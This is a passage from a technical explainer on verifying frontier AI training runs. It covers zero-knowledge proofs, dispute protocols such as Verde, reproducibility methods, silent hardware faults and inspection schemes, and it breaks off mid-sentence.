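A developer's data, code and weights are secret, so a proof about a training run would also need to be zero-knowledge. Even a short proof can leak information if it isn't. Each of Sable's proofs, which are not zero-knowledge, reveals a few values calculated from the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, a similar system that Anthropic released in November 2026, does hide the weights, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

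### Sumcheck and lookup tables

Most proof systems for neural networks use the sumcheck protocol, which checks a whole sum at once, because nearly all the multiplications in a neural network are parts of long sums. Writing a separate constraint for every multiplication would produce an enormous trace.

Take the claim that (1, 2, 3, 4) · (5, 6, 7, 8) = 70. The four positions can be numbered in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11, with digits x₁ and x₂. At each position, the first vector's entry is a = 1 + 2x₁ + x₂ and the second's is b = 5 + 2x₁ + x₂. The claim is then that the sum of a × b over all four positions is 70.

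In the first round, the prover sums over x₂ only and leaves x₁ as a variable x, which gives the polynomial 8x² + 28x + 17. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, which are 17 and 53, add up to 70. It then draws a random number, say 3, at which the polynomial equals 173. The prover must now show that the two remaining terms, with x₁ set to 3, add up to 173.

In the second round the prover sends x² + 18x + 77. Its values at 0 and 1 are 77 and 96, which add up to 173 as required. The verifier draws another random number, say 2, and evaluates the polynomial there to get 117. No sum is left, so the verifier only has to check 117 against the vectors. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, a is 9 and b is 13, and 9 × 13 = 117. In a real system these two values come from the prover's commitments.

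A prover who claimed 71 would have to send a false polynomial in the first round, such as 8x² + 29x + 17. This polynomial equals 176 at 3, where the true value is 173, so the prover must defend a new false claim in the next round. Unless a random draw lands on one of the few points where the false and true polynomials agree, the error carries through to the last step, where a check against the committed vectors reveals it.

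Each round halves the number of terms, much as in a rollup dispute, but here the verifier's random numbers replace an opponent who has repeated the computation.

Steps in a neural network that are not sums of products, such as rounding, activation functions and the softmax (which turns scores into probabilities), would each take many constraints to express directly. The usual solution is a lookup table that lists every permitted input with its output. The prover then shows that each input-output pair in the trace appears in the table.

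A method called LogUp does this for all the lookups together. Suppose that the trace uses entry 2 twice and entry 5 once. The prover declares how often it used each row of the table, and the verifier tests the following equation at a random X:

1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 5) = 2/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 5)

The left side has one term for each lookup, and the right side has one for each table row used, with the declared count as its numerator. Looking up a value that isn't in the table adds a term on the left that no term on the right can match.

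Arithmetic in a finite field wraps around at p, so a prover could cheat by using the same forbidden value p times, since the p terms would add up to zero. One pass of a 16,384-token text through a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 700 billion lookups, hundreds of times more than Sable's p of roughly two billion, so Sable splits them into batches smaller than p. It also puts limits on the numbers in every equation, because otherwise a result wrong by exactly p would pass.

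With these tools, Sable took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove that the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B had processed 4,096 tokens. Across Solberg's tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

### Proving a processor, and proving a proof

Writing constraints by hand for every new program is slow, and a mistake in them can let false results through. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, needs them only once. Its constraints describe a simple processor, usually one that follows the open RISC-V design, and the prover shows that this processor ran a given program correctly. *Embedded Blockchain Infrastructure Management (eBIM)* (2026) describes an early example, Zeth, which the company RISC Zero introduced in 2023. Zeth took existing software for executing Ethereum blocks, compiled it for RISC-V and proved it instruction by instruction. (Despite the name,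 many zkVMs produce proofs that are succinct but not zero-knowledge.)

A program takes much more computation to prove when it relies on operations that the simulated processor handles badly. *Verifiable, Privacy-Preserving and Collaborative Multi-Objective Optimization with NSGA-II on Blockchain* (2026) measured this on a program for choosing an investment portfolio. Scoring the candidate portfolios took 17% of the program's normal running time but 74% of its instructions in the zkVM. The zkVM had no hardware for arithmetic on decimal fractions, so it had to imitate each operation with many simpler ones. Neural networks consist almost entirely of this arithmetic, which is a good reason to build special-purpose proof systems for them.

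Long computations also need recursion, which means proving that another proof is valid. The prover cuts the trace into segments and proves them separately, often on different GPUs. Checking a proof is a computation, so the prover can then prove that two proofs both passed the check and that the second segment starts where the first one ended. Merging pairs this way turns 1,000 proofs into one after ten levels.

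Recursion makes proving slower. In 2025 ZKsync, a rollup project, reported that its Airbender zkVM needed about 35 seconds to prove an Ethereum block on one GPU, and 17 seconds without the recursive stage. The recursive stage makes the final proof small enough to post on a blockchain. Sable doesn't yet have a complete recursive stage. Its proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

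### What proofs cost on Ethereum

Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, and its developers want the computers that maintain the chain to be able to check a proof of each block instead of re-executing it. *push0* (2026) gives the target for "real-time" proving as 99% of blocks proved within 10 seconds. It also reports that the company Succinct had earlier proved 93% of blocks in real time using 200 GPUs.

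The hardware requirement has since fallen quickly. In July, Sun (2026) reported in *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* that the OpenVM zkVM proved blocks in 5.0 seconds on average, and 99% of them in 9.7 seconds or less, on four consumer graphics cards. The test covered 7,200 blocks, or one day of Ethereum. In October, ZKsync met the target on a single GPU with a new version of Airbender, proving all 7,200 blocks in its test in less than 12 seconds each, according to EconoTimes' *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving* (2026).

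This is now cheap. Solberg used the same model of GPU and priced 92.5 seconds of proving at 6.4 cents, or about $2.50 an hour. At that rate, running a GPU continuously costs about $60 a day, or less than a cent per block.

The overhead of proving is still high. The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving* describes a demonstration on a block of 143 transactions and gives the work as over 600 million processor instructions per block. An ordinary processor core can execute that many in under a second. Ethereum can tolerate the overhead because the computation is so small and because each of its thousands of full nodes would otherwise have to repeat it, as Donno (2022) explains in *Optimistic and Validity Rollups*.

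If executing a block costs c, proving it costs k times as much, and each of n nodes can check the proof at a cost of v, then the proof saves work overall when

k × c + n × v < n × c, or k < n × (1 − v/c)

According to *Scaling the L1 to Gigagas with Real-Time Proving*, checking a proof takes milliseconds even on very cheap hardware, so v is small. With 10,000 nodes, proving could take thousands of times as much compute as executing once and still use less in total than having every node execute.

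For AI training, by contrast, n is 1 if one regulator checks one run, so the proof can never reduce the total work. It could still be useful, because the regulator wouldn't need a cluster and the developer wouldn't have to hand over its data. But there is also far more computation to prove. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations for every instruction in a 600-million-instruction block.

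Even on Ethereum, proofs have not replaced re-execution. A trial on the Sepolia test network had produced more than 36,000 block proofs by late October, each in six or seven seconds. Validators there still execute the blocks, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026). Optimistic rollups also still handle more volume than validity rollups. In *Empirical Analysis of TEE-Enabled Rollup Designs*, Bărbieru, Libert and colleagues (2026) attribute this to optimistic rollups' lower costs when nobody disputes a claim.

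Attackers can also exploit the computation needed for proving. Rollups charge users mainly for execution, and some operations take little computation to execute but a great deal to prove. Chaliasos and colleagues filled blocks with such operations and found that an attacker could delay a rollup's proofs by more than eight hours and leave its operator with a loss of about $42 per block. The rollups they warned have since applied at least some of the fixes.

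### What a valid proof leaves to trust

A valid proof shows that a particular program, given particular inputs, produced a particular output. It doesn't show that the program was the right one. Sable proves an integer version of each language model, because the original uses rounded fractions. On one standard text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original only 86% of the time, so a proof about the integer version doesn't establish what the original would have produced. Similarly, a verifier of a training run would have to know that the proved program actually counts every operation or filters out the forbidden data.

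The inputs matter just as much. A rollup's contract already holds the previous root and the posted data, so an operator can't substitute others. The verifier of a secret training run would have only a commitment to the dataset, so it could confirm that the developer used the committed data, but not where the data came from or whether its description was honest.

Bugs in the proof software are another risk. If the constraints leave out a rule, a prover can break that rule and still produce a proof that passes. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, warns that an attacker who can forge proofs can do anything, including creating money from nothing. Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026), in *zkEVM Security Sprint*, add that the many parts of a zkVM can be unsound in combination even if each is sound on its own. Anthropic checked the mathematical design of FlashProve's protocol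 by computer, but Solberg notes that the programs that carry it out have only been through ordinary testing. One safeguard is to use several independent proof systems. The Block's *Ethereum devs plan Layer 1 zkEVM rollout* describes a plan for validators to check three separate proofs of each block, so that a bug in one system would not be enough to get a false block accepted.

Some proof systems also depend on a setup ceremony. In the protocol that Chen and colleagues explain, someone picks the random point z in advance, publishes it in encoded form and destroys the original. Anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs, just as the prover in the earlier example could have passed off 25 as the answer if they had known that z would be 1. Hash-based systems avoid this by deriving a new z for each proof.

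All of these systems rest on mathematical assumptions, and some of those have already failed. Engineers measure security in bits, where 100 bits means a forger should need around 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. Many of the hash-based systems built for Ethereum relied on unproven conjectures to reach their advertised security level, and researchers disproved several of those conjectures in 2025. Kadianakis writes that a system advertised at 100 bits might have offered only 80, which would make forgery about a million times easier. The Ethereum Foundation responded by asking designers for security levels they can prove from established results, with a target of 128 bits by the end of 2026. OpenVM had reached 100 bits by July.

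A large quantum computer would break proof systems that build their commitments from elliptic curves. These systems depend on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms, and an efficient quantum algorithm for that problem has existed since the 1990s. They include Groth16, whose proofs consist of three elements, and the prototype in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is meant for proofs about the training of language models. Hash-based systems such as Sable and FlashProve have no known weakness of this kind, but their proofs are much larger. A verifier who checked an elliptic-curve proof before such a computer existed could still rely on the result, but a proof first produced afterwards would be worthless.

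## Can a dispute over a training run be narrowed to one operation?

Producing a validity proof takes many times as much computation as the work it covers, whereas a dispute takes little more than running the work twice. Challenge-based verification is therefore the more obvious candidate for something as large as a training run, but the method used in rollups doesn't transfer directly. A rollup's simulated processor executes one instruction at a time and updates a Merkle tree every time it writes to memory, so that either party can later show what the memory held. GPUs get their speed from doing thousands of operations at once, and neural networks write to memory constantly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the overhead of this bookkeeping has kept rollup-style disputes out of machine learning.

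A protocol for training therefore needs larger units than single instructions. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Verde* that first finds the training step at which two runs diverge, and then the operator within that step. An operator here is one operation on whole arrays of numbers, such as a matrix multiplication. They designed Verde for a customer who pays two companies to do the same training job and trusts neither, but it would also work for a developer and a challenger who has repeated the developer's run.

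### Finding the step

Both parties begin with the same initial weights, data, code and random seeds, and each saves N checkpoints at equal intervals during its run. If the final models differ, each party sends the referee the hashes of its checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair of hashes that doesn't match. The parties then reload the last checkpoint they agree on and repeat the training up to the first one they dispute, this time saving N checkpoints at closer intervals. They repeat this process until the checkpoints are one training step apart.

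Suppose a run has 100,000 steps, N = 100, and the two versions diverge at step 61,237. The original checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the hashes match at step 61,000 and differ at 62,000. The parties repeat those 1,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 10, and find that the hashes match at 61,230 and differ at 61,240. They then repeat those 10 steps, hash the state after each one, and find that the hashes first differ at step 61,237. The search takes three rounds. A run of 975,000 steps would also take three, since three rounds with N = 100 can cover a million steps.

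Each party repeated 1,010 steps, or about 1% of the run. In general the repeated fraction is at most

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

which is under 6% for N = 20 and under 1.1% for N = 100. A rollup-style halving search is the case N = 2, where the parties would end up repeating as much training as the original run contained. On a run that took 54 days, 1% is about 13 hours on the full cluster, and the 5.3% for N = 20 is nearly three days.

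More checkpoints mean less repeated training but more storage. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two extra numbers for every weight, so at four bytes per number a checkpoint takes 12 bytes per parameter, or about 4.9 terabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters. Twenty checkpoints take about 97 terabytes and a hundred take about 490. A company with a cluster large enough to train such a model should be able to store either amount easily. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, whose design keeps 81 terabytes of recent weights, call that modest compared with the storage such clusters already have.

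Hashing time is a better reason to limit the number of checkpoints. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter model on one ordinary machine. At that speed, hashing a checkpoint of the larger model would take nearly 13 minutes. A cluster could divide the work and hash a hundred checkpoints in the background during a run, but hashing after each of 100,000 steps would be much more burdensome.

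### Finding the operator

The referee could now repeat the disputed step, but it would need the entire 4.9-terabyte checkpoint and enough hardware to run the model. The second phase avoids both requirements.

A training step is a fixed graph of operators that covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer's update. Both parties rerun the disputed step and write a short record for each operator. Each record lists the operation, the operators its inputs came from, and the hash of every input and output array. The checkpoint hash from the first phase is the Merkle root of these records, so a party can't commit to one version of the step and then defend another. The referee compares the two lists of records in order and stops at the first pair that differs.

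The referee can often settle the dispute without doing any arithmetic. If the parties' records name different operations or connections, the referee checks them against the agreed description of the model. If the records give different hashes for an input, that input came from either the starting checkpoint or an earlier operator. Both parties have already accepted the checkpoint's hash and the records of every earlier operator, so only one of them can show that its input matches what they accepted.

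In the remaining case, both parties put the same arrays into the same operation and report different results. The referee then asks for the inputs and runs the operation itself. One of the larger matrices in Llama 3.1 405B has 16,384 × 53,248 entries, or about 870 million weights. At four bytes each, they take up 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on a single GPU. The parties can narrow the dispute further by splitting a large operation into smaller ones. In a multiplication by this matrix, each entry in the result is a sum of 16,384 products, which the referee could recompute from about 130 kilobytes of inputs.

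Allen and colleagues note that a smart contract can't easily act as this referee, because even one matrix multiplication is too much computation for it. Smart contracts on Ethereum also have no built-in arithmetic for decimal fractions. A regulator with one server has neither problem, so the referee's job is probably easier in AI governance than on a blockchain.

The challenger's job is much harder. Verde at least doubles the total computation, because two parties have to carry it out in full before anyone knows whether there is a dispute. Re-executing a rollup costs about a dollar an hour, whereas published estimates that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues collected put the cost of a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B at $60 million to $120 million. The challenger would also need the developer's data and code. The referee still reaches the correct result if one party is honest, but if both are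 dishonest, it can expose one of them and accept a wrong result from the other.

The figures for repeated training come from the formula above, not from timed disputes. Arun and colleagues implemented the protocol, but their published measurements concern the separate problem of getting two honest parties to produce the same hashes.

### Why honest runs differ

Computers store decimal fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

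A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and combines their partial results. How it splits the sum depends on the number of cores, the size of the memory and the method the software uses. The order in which it combines the results can depend on which thread finishes first. Two models of GPU can therefore both follow the floating-point standard and still produce sums that differ in the last digits.

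Each training step starts from the previous step's results, so differences between runs grow. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU, using identical software versions and random seeds, with the software's deterministic settings on. Repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical results, but runs on different types drifted steadily apart and produced different models.

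These models may be equally good, but their hashes are completely different. In Verde, the search would probably end at one of the first few steps of the run, and the referee would blame an honest party, as it would on a rollup without deterministic execution. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) counts this as one of the two main weaknesses of optimistic verification.

Verification by dispute therefore needs either bitwise reproducibility, where repeating a computation gives exactly the same bits, or another definition of a correct result. Researchers have tried at least three approaches.

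### Fixing the order

The most direct solution is to make everyone add in the same order. RepOps, the software library that accompanies Verde, does this for the common operators. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a separate sum, so a GPU can compute thousands of entries at once in any order without affecting the result. RepOps still computes entries in parallel, but it adds the terms within each entry one after another. It also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials, which otherwise differ between chips.

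Arun and colleagues tested RepOps on both training and inference (using a trained model). On an A100 GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, it increased training time for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 67% and inference time by 58%. The slowdown depends heavily on the model and the chip. On the older T4, RepOps increased training time for the same model by 374%. On the A100, the increase was 312% for DistilBERT, a language model with only 66 million parameters, partly because small matrices leave much of the chip idle when the order is fixed. The researchers lacked the GPU memory to fully train an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so they measured a less demanding form of fine-tuning and found an overhead of 126%.

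If both parties use RepOps at an overhead of 67%, the arrangement costs about 3.3 times as much as one ordinary run. That is still far less than a cryptographic proof would cost, but it is a large added expense for a developer who would otherwise spend $100 million.

RepOps also works only on a single GPU and only with 32-bit numbers. Llama 3.1 405B used 16,384 GPUs, and developers usually train large models with 16-bit numbers because chips process them much faster. Arun and colleagues think the same principle would extend to many GPUs if the order in which machines combine their results were also fixed, but they left this for later work. The 16-bit formats may be a bigger obstacle, because RepOps relies on all chips rounding in the same way, and fewer chips follow a common standard at that precision.

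### Logging the rounding

Srivastava and colleagues let the chips add in any order and try to remove the resulting differences afterwards. Both parties compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after each layer of the network. Since the two chips' 64-bit results differ only in the last digits, rounding usually produces the same number on both.

Rounding fails when a value lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. Suppose the parties round to whole numbers, and one chip computes 2.4999 where the other computes 2.5001. The first result becomes 2 and the second becomes 3, a much larger difference than before. To prevent this, the developer logs the direction in which it rounded, and an auditor who repeats the run follows the log wherever their own value falls on the other side of a boundary.

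With this method, the auditor reproduced the developer's weights bit for bit across every pairing of the three GPU types, both when training ResNet-50 (an image classifier with 23 million parameters) from scratch and when fine-tuning GPT-2 (a language model with 117 million). The method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

The main drawback is the size of the log, which for GPT-2 is about 20 megabytes per 512-token step after compression. At that rate, a run of 15.6 trillion tokens would produce about 600 petabytes, and a larger model would add to that because it has far more intermediate values. Nearly all of the log would be useless. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, out of tens of millions of entries for GPT-2 and hundreds of millions for ResNet-50, but the developer can't tell in advance which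 entries those will be. When rounding dropped five or six more bits, the auditor needed no corrections and the models performed about as well, although training slowed further.

Computing at a higher precision than the model needs may be just as expensive for a large developer, who chose a low precision for its speed. Arun and colleagues also object that nothing guarantees the differences between chips will stay within the extra digits.

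A dishonest developer could choose which way to round each borderline value. With n such values, it could in principle produce 2ⁿ different models and pick the one it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives it little power, because all of these models come from the agreed data and settings, and borderline values are rare. Choosing rounding directions also wouldn't help a developer misreport compute, because rounding either way takes the same number of operations.

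### Accepting small differences

The third approach allows results to differ within a tolerance instead of requiring identical bits. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) accepts a result if it differs from the challenger's by no more than honest results vary between chips. It is difficult to choose a tolerance that no honest party exceeds and no cheater can exploit.

One option is to calculate the worst case. When a computer adds k + 1 numbers, the total rounding error is at most about k × u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error from a single rounding (2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers). For k = 16,384, that limit is about 0.1% of the sum. In practice, some rounding errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. If they are independent, the total error will almost always be below 4 × √k × u, or about 0.003% of the sum, a limit 32 times tighter.

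The other option is to base the tolerance on measured differences. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU, recorded how much each operator's results differed, and set the tolerance at three times the largest differences. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the calculated limits.

They then tested an attack that added small changes to the output of every operator, staying within the tolerance each time, to push the model towards a different answer. Under the measured tolerances, the attack never succeeded on any of the three models they attacked, even when they tripled the tolerances. Under the tighter of the two calculated limits, it succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on the language model Qwen3-8B. In 1,000 honest runs, the measured tolerances never triggered a dispute.

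TAO hardly slows the model down (the overhead on Qwen3-8B was 0.3%) because it uses the chip manufacturer's own software. In a dispute, the challenger does between 0.4 and 1.2 times as much computation as one pass through the model.

But the measured tolerances add a trust assumption. If the final operator's result is within the calculated limit but outside the measured one, a committee recomputes it and votes. The outcome is reliable only if most members are honest, whereas Verde needs just one honest party. Rival states would have to agree on who sits on the committee, although the members would need very little computing power.

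All of these results are for inference. Yao and colleagues suggest extending TAO to training by searching for the first bad step and then for the bad operator, as Verde does, but they did not test this, and it would be a substantial change. Two honest runs on different chips diverge, so after thousands of steps their checkpoints would differ by far more than any tolerance for a single operator. The challenger could avoid this by starting every step from the developer's checkpoint, but it would then need all 100,000 checkpoints, or about 490 petabytes of data.

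Training also gives a cheater far more opportunity to exploit the tolerance. The published attacks had only a single pass to work with, while a developer could use up the tolerance on every operator in every step, always pushing in the same direction. An older scheme called proof-of-learning (2021) also compared checkpoints and accepted small differences, and Srivastava and colleagues cite several successful attempts to forge its evidence. The risk is mainly to claims about the procedure or the resulting model. Claims about compute are less exposed because a small change to a number doesn't add or hide operations.

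Allen and colleagues, whose survey shares two authors with *TAO*, leave open which of these methods suits training best. On present evidence, fixing the order seems the most promising for a large run, because it leaves no tolerance to exploit and no enormous log to store. It also adds much less overhead if the parties agree to use the same chips.

### What reproducibility costs on a cluster

RepOps is slow partly because it has to give the same answer on every type of GPU. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues required only that a training run produce the same bits each time on the same type of chip with the same software. They achieved this by choosing the repeatable versions of existing routines instead of writing new ones. They aim to support proofs, but a dispute between two parties with matching hardware needs the same property.

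They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, a step took 540 milliseconds instead of 532, an overhead of 1.6%. The overhead rose to 3.9% at 4,096 tokens and 8.2% at 8,192. Ordinary matrix multiplications accounted for about 0.8% and communication between the GPUs for almost nothing.

Most of the slowdown came from attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. In the backward pass, many threads add to the same totals, and the repeatable version makes them do so one at a time. The backward pass of attention alone ran 23% to 82% slower, and the slowdown grew with the length of the text. A newer way of scheduling the work recovers some of the loss, running 1.28 times as fast as the usual repeatable version. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider building a repeatable routine with an overhead below 5% on long texts the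 most important engineering problem in this part of their design.

The way a developer divides the model among GPUs also matters. In the test, each GPU processed its own share of the batch and held a share of the weights (fully sharded data parallelism). Large runs usually add tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix multiplications among the GPUs in one server, which must then add up their partial results in every layer. For messages above 128 megabytes, the fast routine for this addition did not give repeatable results. The two settings that gave repeatable results were 64% and 89% slower at moving data.

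It is unclear how much this would slow a whole training step, and the team had not measured it. The paper says in one place that the better setting could add 6% to 10%, and in another that the effect is likely to be small because the GPUs can communicate and compute at the same time. The paper proposes writing a special routine for this one task, which should be feasible because the number of GPUs and the size of the messages never change during a run.

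Their cost estimate for Llama 3.1 405B nevertheless applies the range of 1.6% to 8.2%, or $1.6 million to $8.2 million on a $100 million run. This assumes that a percentage measured on eight GPUs holds for 16,384 GPUs and a model 58 times as large, and it leaves out tensor parallelism. It also assumes sequences of no more than 8,192 tokens. The overhead roughly doubled each time the sequence length did, so another doubling could bring it to around 16%. However, a larger model spends a smaller share of its time on attention at any given length, which lowers the overhead. The estimate could be too high or too low, and only a test on a large cluster would show which. It doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models.

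Even at 8%, this overhead is much lower than that of RepOps, but the challenger needs the same type of chip, the same software versions, and a record of the exact order in which the machines combined their results. A state that could not buy the developer's chips would have to use methods that work across different hardware.

### When the hardware is wrong

Even if two parties have done everything needed for bitwise reproducibility, their runs can still differ because chips sometimes return wrong results without signalling an error. This is called silent data corruption. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the usual cause is a hidden defect that causes errors only under certain conditions or after long use.

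These errors can be hard to notice during training. The same paper found that they can leave the loss (the measure of the model's prediction errors) almost unchanged while the weights drift away from their correct values. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) describe a wider range of effects in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. Some errors look like harmless numerical noise, while others cause sudden jumps in the loss or stop the model from improving.

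Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 silent errors in a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. They base this on published rates of one error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours and a run of about 10 million GPU-hours. If the run took 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, it used about 21 million GPU-hours, and the range would be roughly 200 to 2,100. Both ranges are estimates, not counts from an actual run, and current chips may have quite different error rates.

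Even the lowest figure would be a serious problem for a dispute protocol. With 100 errors in 100,000 steps, each 1,000-step interval between checkpoints would contain about one error on average, and the challenger's run would contain a similar number. Two honest parties would almost never finish with the same hash, and every search would lead the referee to an operator that one of the parties had computed incorrectly.

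The honest developer also could not defend itself. Verde has both parties repeat the disputed step and produce records that match the hashes they committed to earlier. A fault will usually not recur, so the developer's second attempt would give the correct result and contradict its own commitment. A party in this position would lose its bond in a rollup, and under an international agreement it would be accused of falsifying a training run.

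The parties could keep searching after they find an error. The steps that follow a fault are correct given the corrupted weights, so the challenger can load the developer's state from just after the fault and resume there. But if each search repeats 1% of the training, finding 100 faults takes as much computation as another full run.

Catching the errors before they enter the record would be better. Altenbernd and colleagues propose a detector that checks for suspicious updates and repeats the latest step when it finds one. They showed that this limits the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. If the developer did this before committing to each step, the record would contain the corrected step.

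Detectors miss many errors, though. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested its detector by deliberately corrupting values during the forward pass. The detector caught 71% of the faults in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 63% in a smaller Qwen model. It caught 86% and 78% of the faults that changed 100,000 values, but fewer than half of those that changed only ten. False alarms are not a concern. There was one in 1,628 clean steps, so a run of 100,000 steps would have about 60, and each would require repeating one step. If the same detection rates held for a large run with 100 to 1,000 errors, about 30 to 370 would remain in the record.

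A verifier would therefore have to excuse some wrong steps, and a dishonest developer could try to pass off deliberate changes as accidental errors, since a single flipped bit doesn't show whether a defect or a person caused it. Excusing a few hundred steps out of 100,000 would hardly affect a compute claim if each contained only a small error. But a single excused step could hide all the compute used in a separate, undeclared run if the developer used that step to replace the weights with ones from that run.

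The search for the faulty operator offers some protection against this because it shows the referee exactly which values are wrong. A fault in one chip might corrupt ten numbers or 100,000, but it would not replace 405 billion weights with those of a better model, so a limit on the size of an excusable error would rule out that kind of substitution. Small, deliberate changes spread over many steps would be much harder to catch and might be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in the model.

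Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing real hardware faults from cheating as an open problem. Real faults should be random and cluster around known causes, such as a failing row of memory or an overheated chip, so a statistical test might detect faults that don't fit this pattern. Designing such a test would require data on how current AI chips fail, and a careful cheater would imitate whatever pattern the test accepts.

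## Who could challenge the record of a secret training run?

A dispute over a training run can end in a check small enough to run on one server, but a challenger must first repeat the run and get a different result. On a rollup, anyone with enough money can do this, because the transactions are public, re-executing them costs about a dollar an hour, and Ethereum holds the bonds and tracks the time. None of these conditions holds for a frontier training run, which is one that produces one of the most capable models of its day.

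### What a challenger would need

A challenger needs the data, code and weights to re-execute a training run, but for a frontier run these are trade secrets, and for a government they may be military secrets too. Publishing only the commitments wouldn't help, because a challenger can't repeat the training from hashes. The developer can't safely share the material in confidence either, because a challenger who repeated the full run would end up with a working copy of the model.

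The challenger also needs enough chips. Repeating a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's takes 16,384 H100s and costs $60 million to $120 million. The organisations that own that many chips are mostly other AI developers, cloud companies that rent computing to them, and a few governments. A competitor has a good reason to look for fraud, but it would also gain from seeing the developer's data or from delaying a release with a groundless dispute. A cloud company may be reluctant to accuse a customer.

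At this price, the verifier's dilemma becomes much worse. If a challenge costs $100 million and one claim in 20 is false, a challenger breaks even only if the prize for exposing a fraud is $2 billion.

Someone also has to hold the bonds and enforce the outcome. A smart contract could hold the money, but it can act only on what people post to it, so it can't independently check what happened in a data center. Within one country, a court or regulator could do both. Rival states have no equivalent institution that both would trust to hold a large deposit and rule against them.

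Finally, the challenger has to be heard in time. Ethereum's week-long window makes it very expensive to block a challenge, but the developer of a secret run controls the building that contains the evidence and can refuse entry. The best available answer is to penalise the refusal. Baker and colleagues suggest either presuming that a party that won't cooperate has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or treating the refusal itself as a violation.

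Because the run is secret, the parties have to agree in advance on who may inspect the record, and an appointed inspector replaces the open market of challengers. The inspector can't repeat the whole run, so it needs the right to pick parts of the record at random after the developer has committed to all of it. It also needs somewhere to recompute those parts without leaking the data.

Using an inspector avoids the verifier's dilemma in its original form, since the inspector can be paid whether or not anyone cheats. But it gives a weaker guarantee. A rollup is safe if any one of its possible challengers is honest and well funded, whereas this arrangement depends on one inspector being honest, competent and allowed in. That may be less of a problem between rival states, because each would inspect the other and neither would want to overlook a breach.

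### Snapshots, transcripts and retraining

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early design for this kind of inspection. At random moments, firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, interrupts the chip, copies the model weights in the chip's memory and records a hash of the copy. Large models don't fit on one chip, so each chip holds only a share of the weights. The timing has to be random because otherwise the developer could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

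An inspector later selects chips at random, examines them for tampering and collects the hashes. For every hash, the developer has to supply a matching training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in training order, and the checkpoints. At first, the developer hands over only hashes of the transcript. The inspector chooses some segments, and a computer that both sides trust retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next. If the resulting weights are close enough to the recorded ones, the transcript passes.

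The idea of the transcript comes from proof-of-learning, the 2021 scheme that later work showed can be spoofed. Jia and colleagues proposed it to settle who owns a model. Only the company that trained the model should have its intermediate checkpoints. To check a claim, a verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and retrains between them, which takes far less computation than repeating the run.

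Shavit's scheme needs a protocol that is harder to fool than proof-of-learning, which was designed to catch thieves who falsely claim to own a model. Such a thief has only the finished weights and a limited budget. A developer hiding a breach also has the true training transcript, and might be willing to spend as much on the forgery as on the run. No method was known to be secure against such a developer, and the paper leaves this as an open problem.

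The inspector does have some advantages. The developer must commit to a transcript before learning how the inspector will test it, and inspectors can keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does. The firmware could also log a hash of the data and settings when the run begins, before anyone knows which weights the snapshots will capture, so the developer can't prepare a false transcript that leads to those weights. Logging this hash at the start works poorly for online reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during the run.

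The number of inspections is manageable for large runs. Suppose a rule sets a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP. A snapshot from before the run reaches the limit proves nothing, because the developer could have stopped there, so only the operations beyond it can give the developer away. Now suppose that a developer with 100,000 H100s performs another 10²⁵ operations within 30 days. At peak speed this takes about 3,800 of the chips, or 3.8%. If each chip saves a snapshot once every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will have saved at least one. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.6% chance of exposing the run, and the chance that s chips all miss it is

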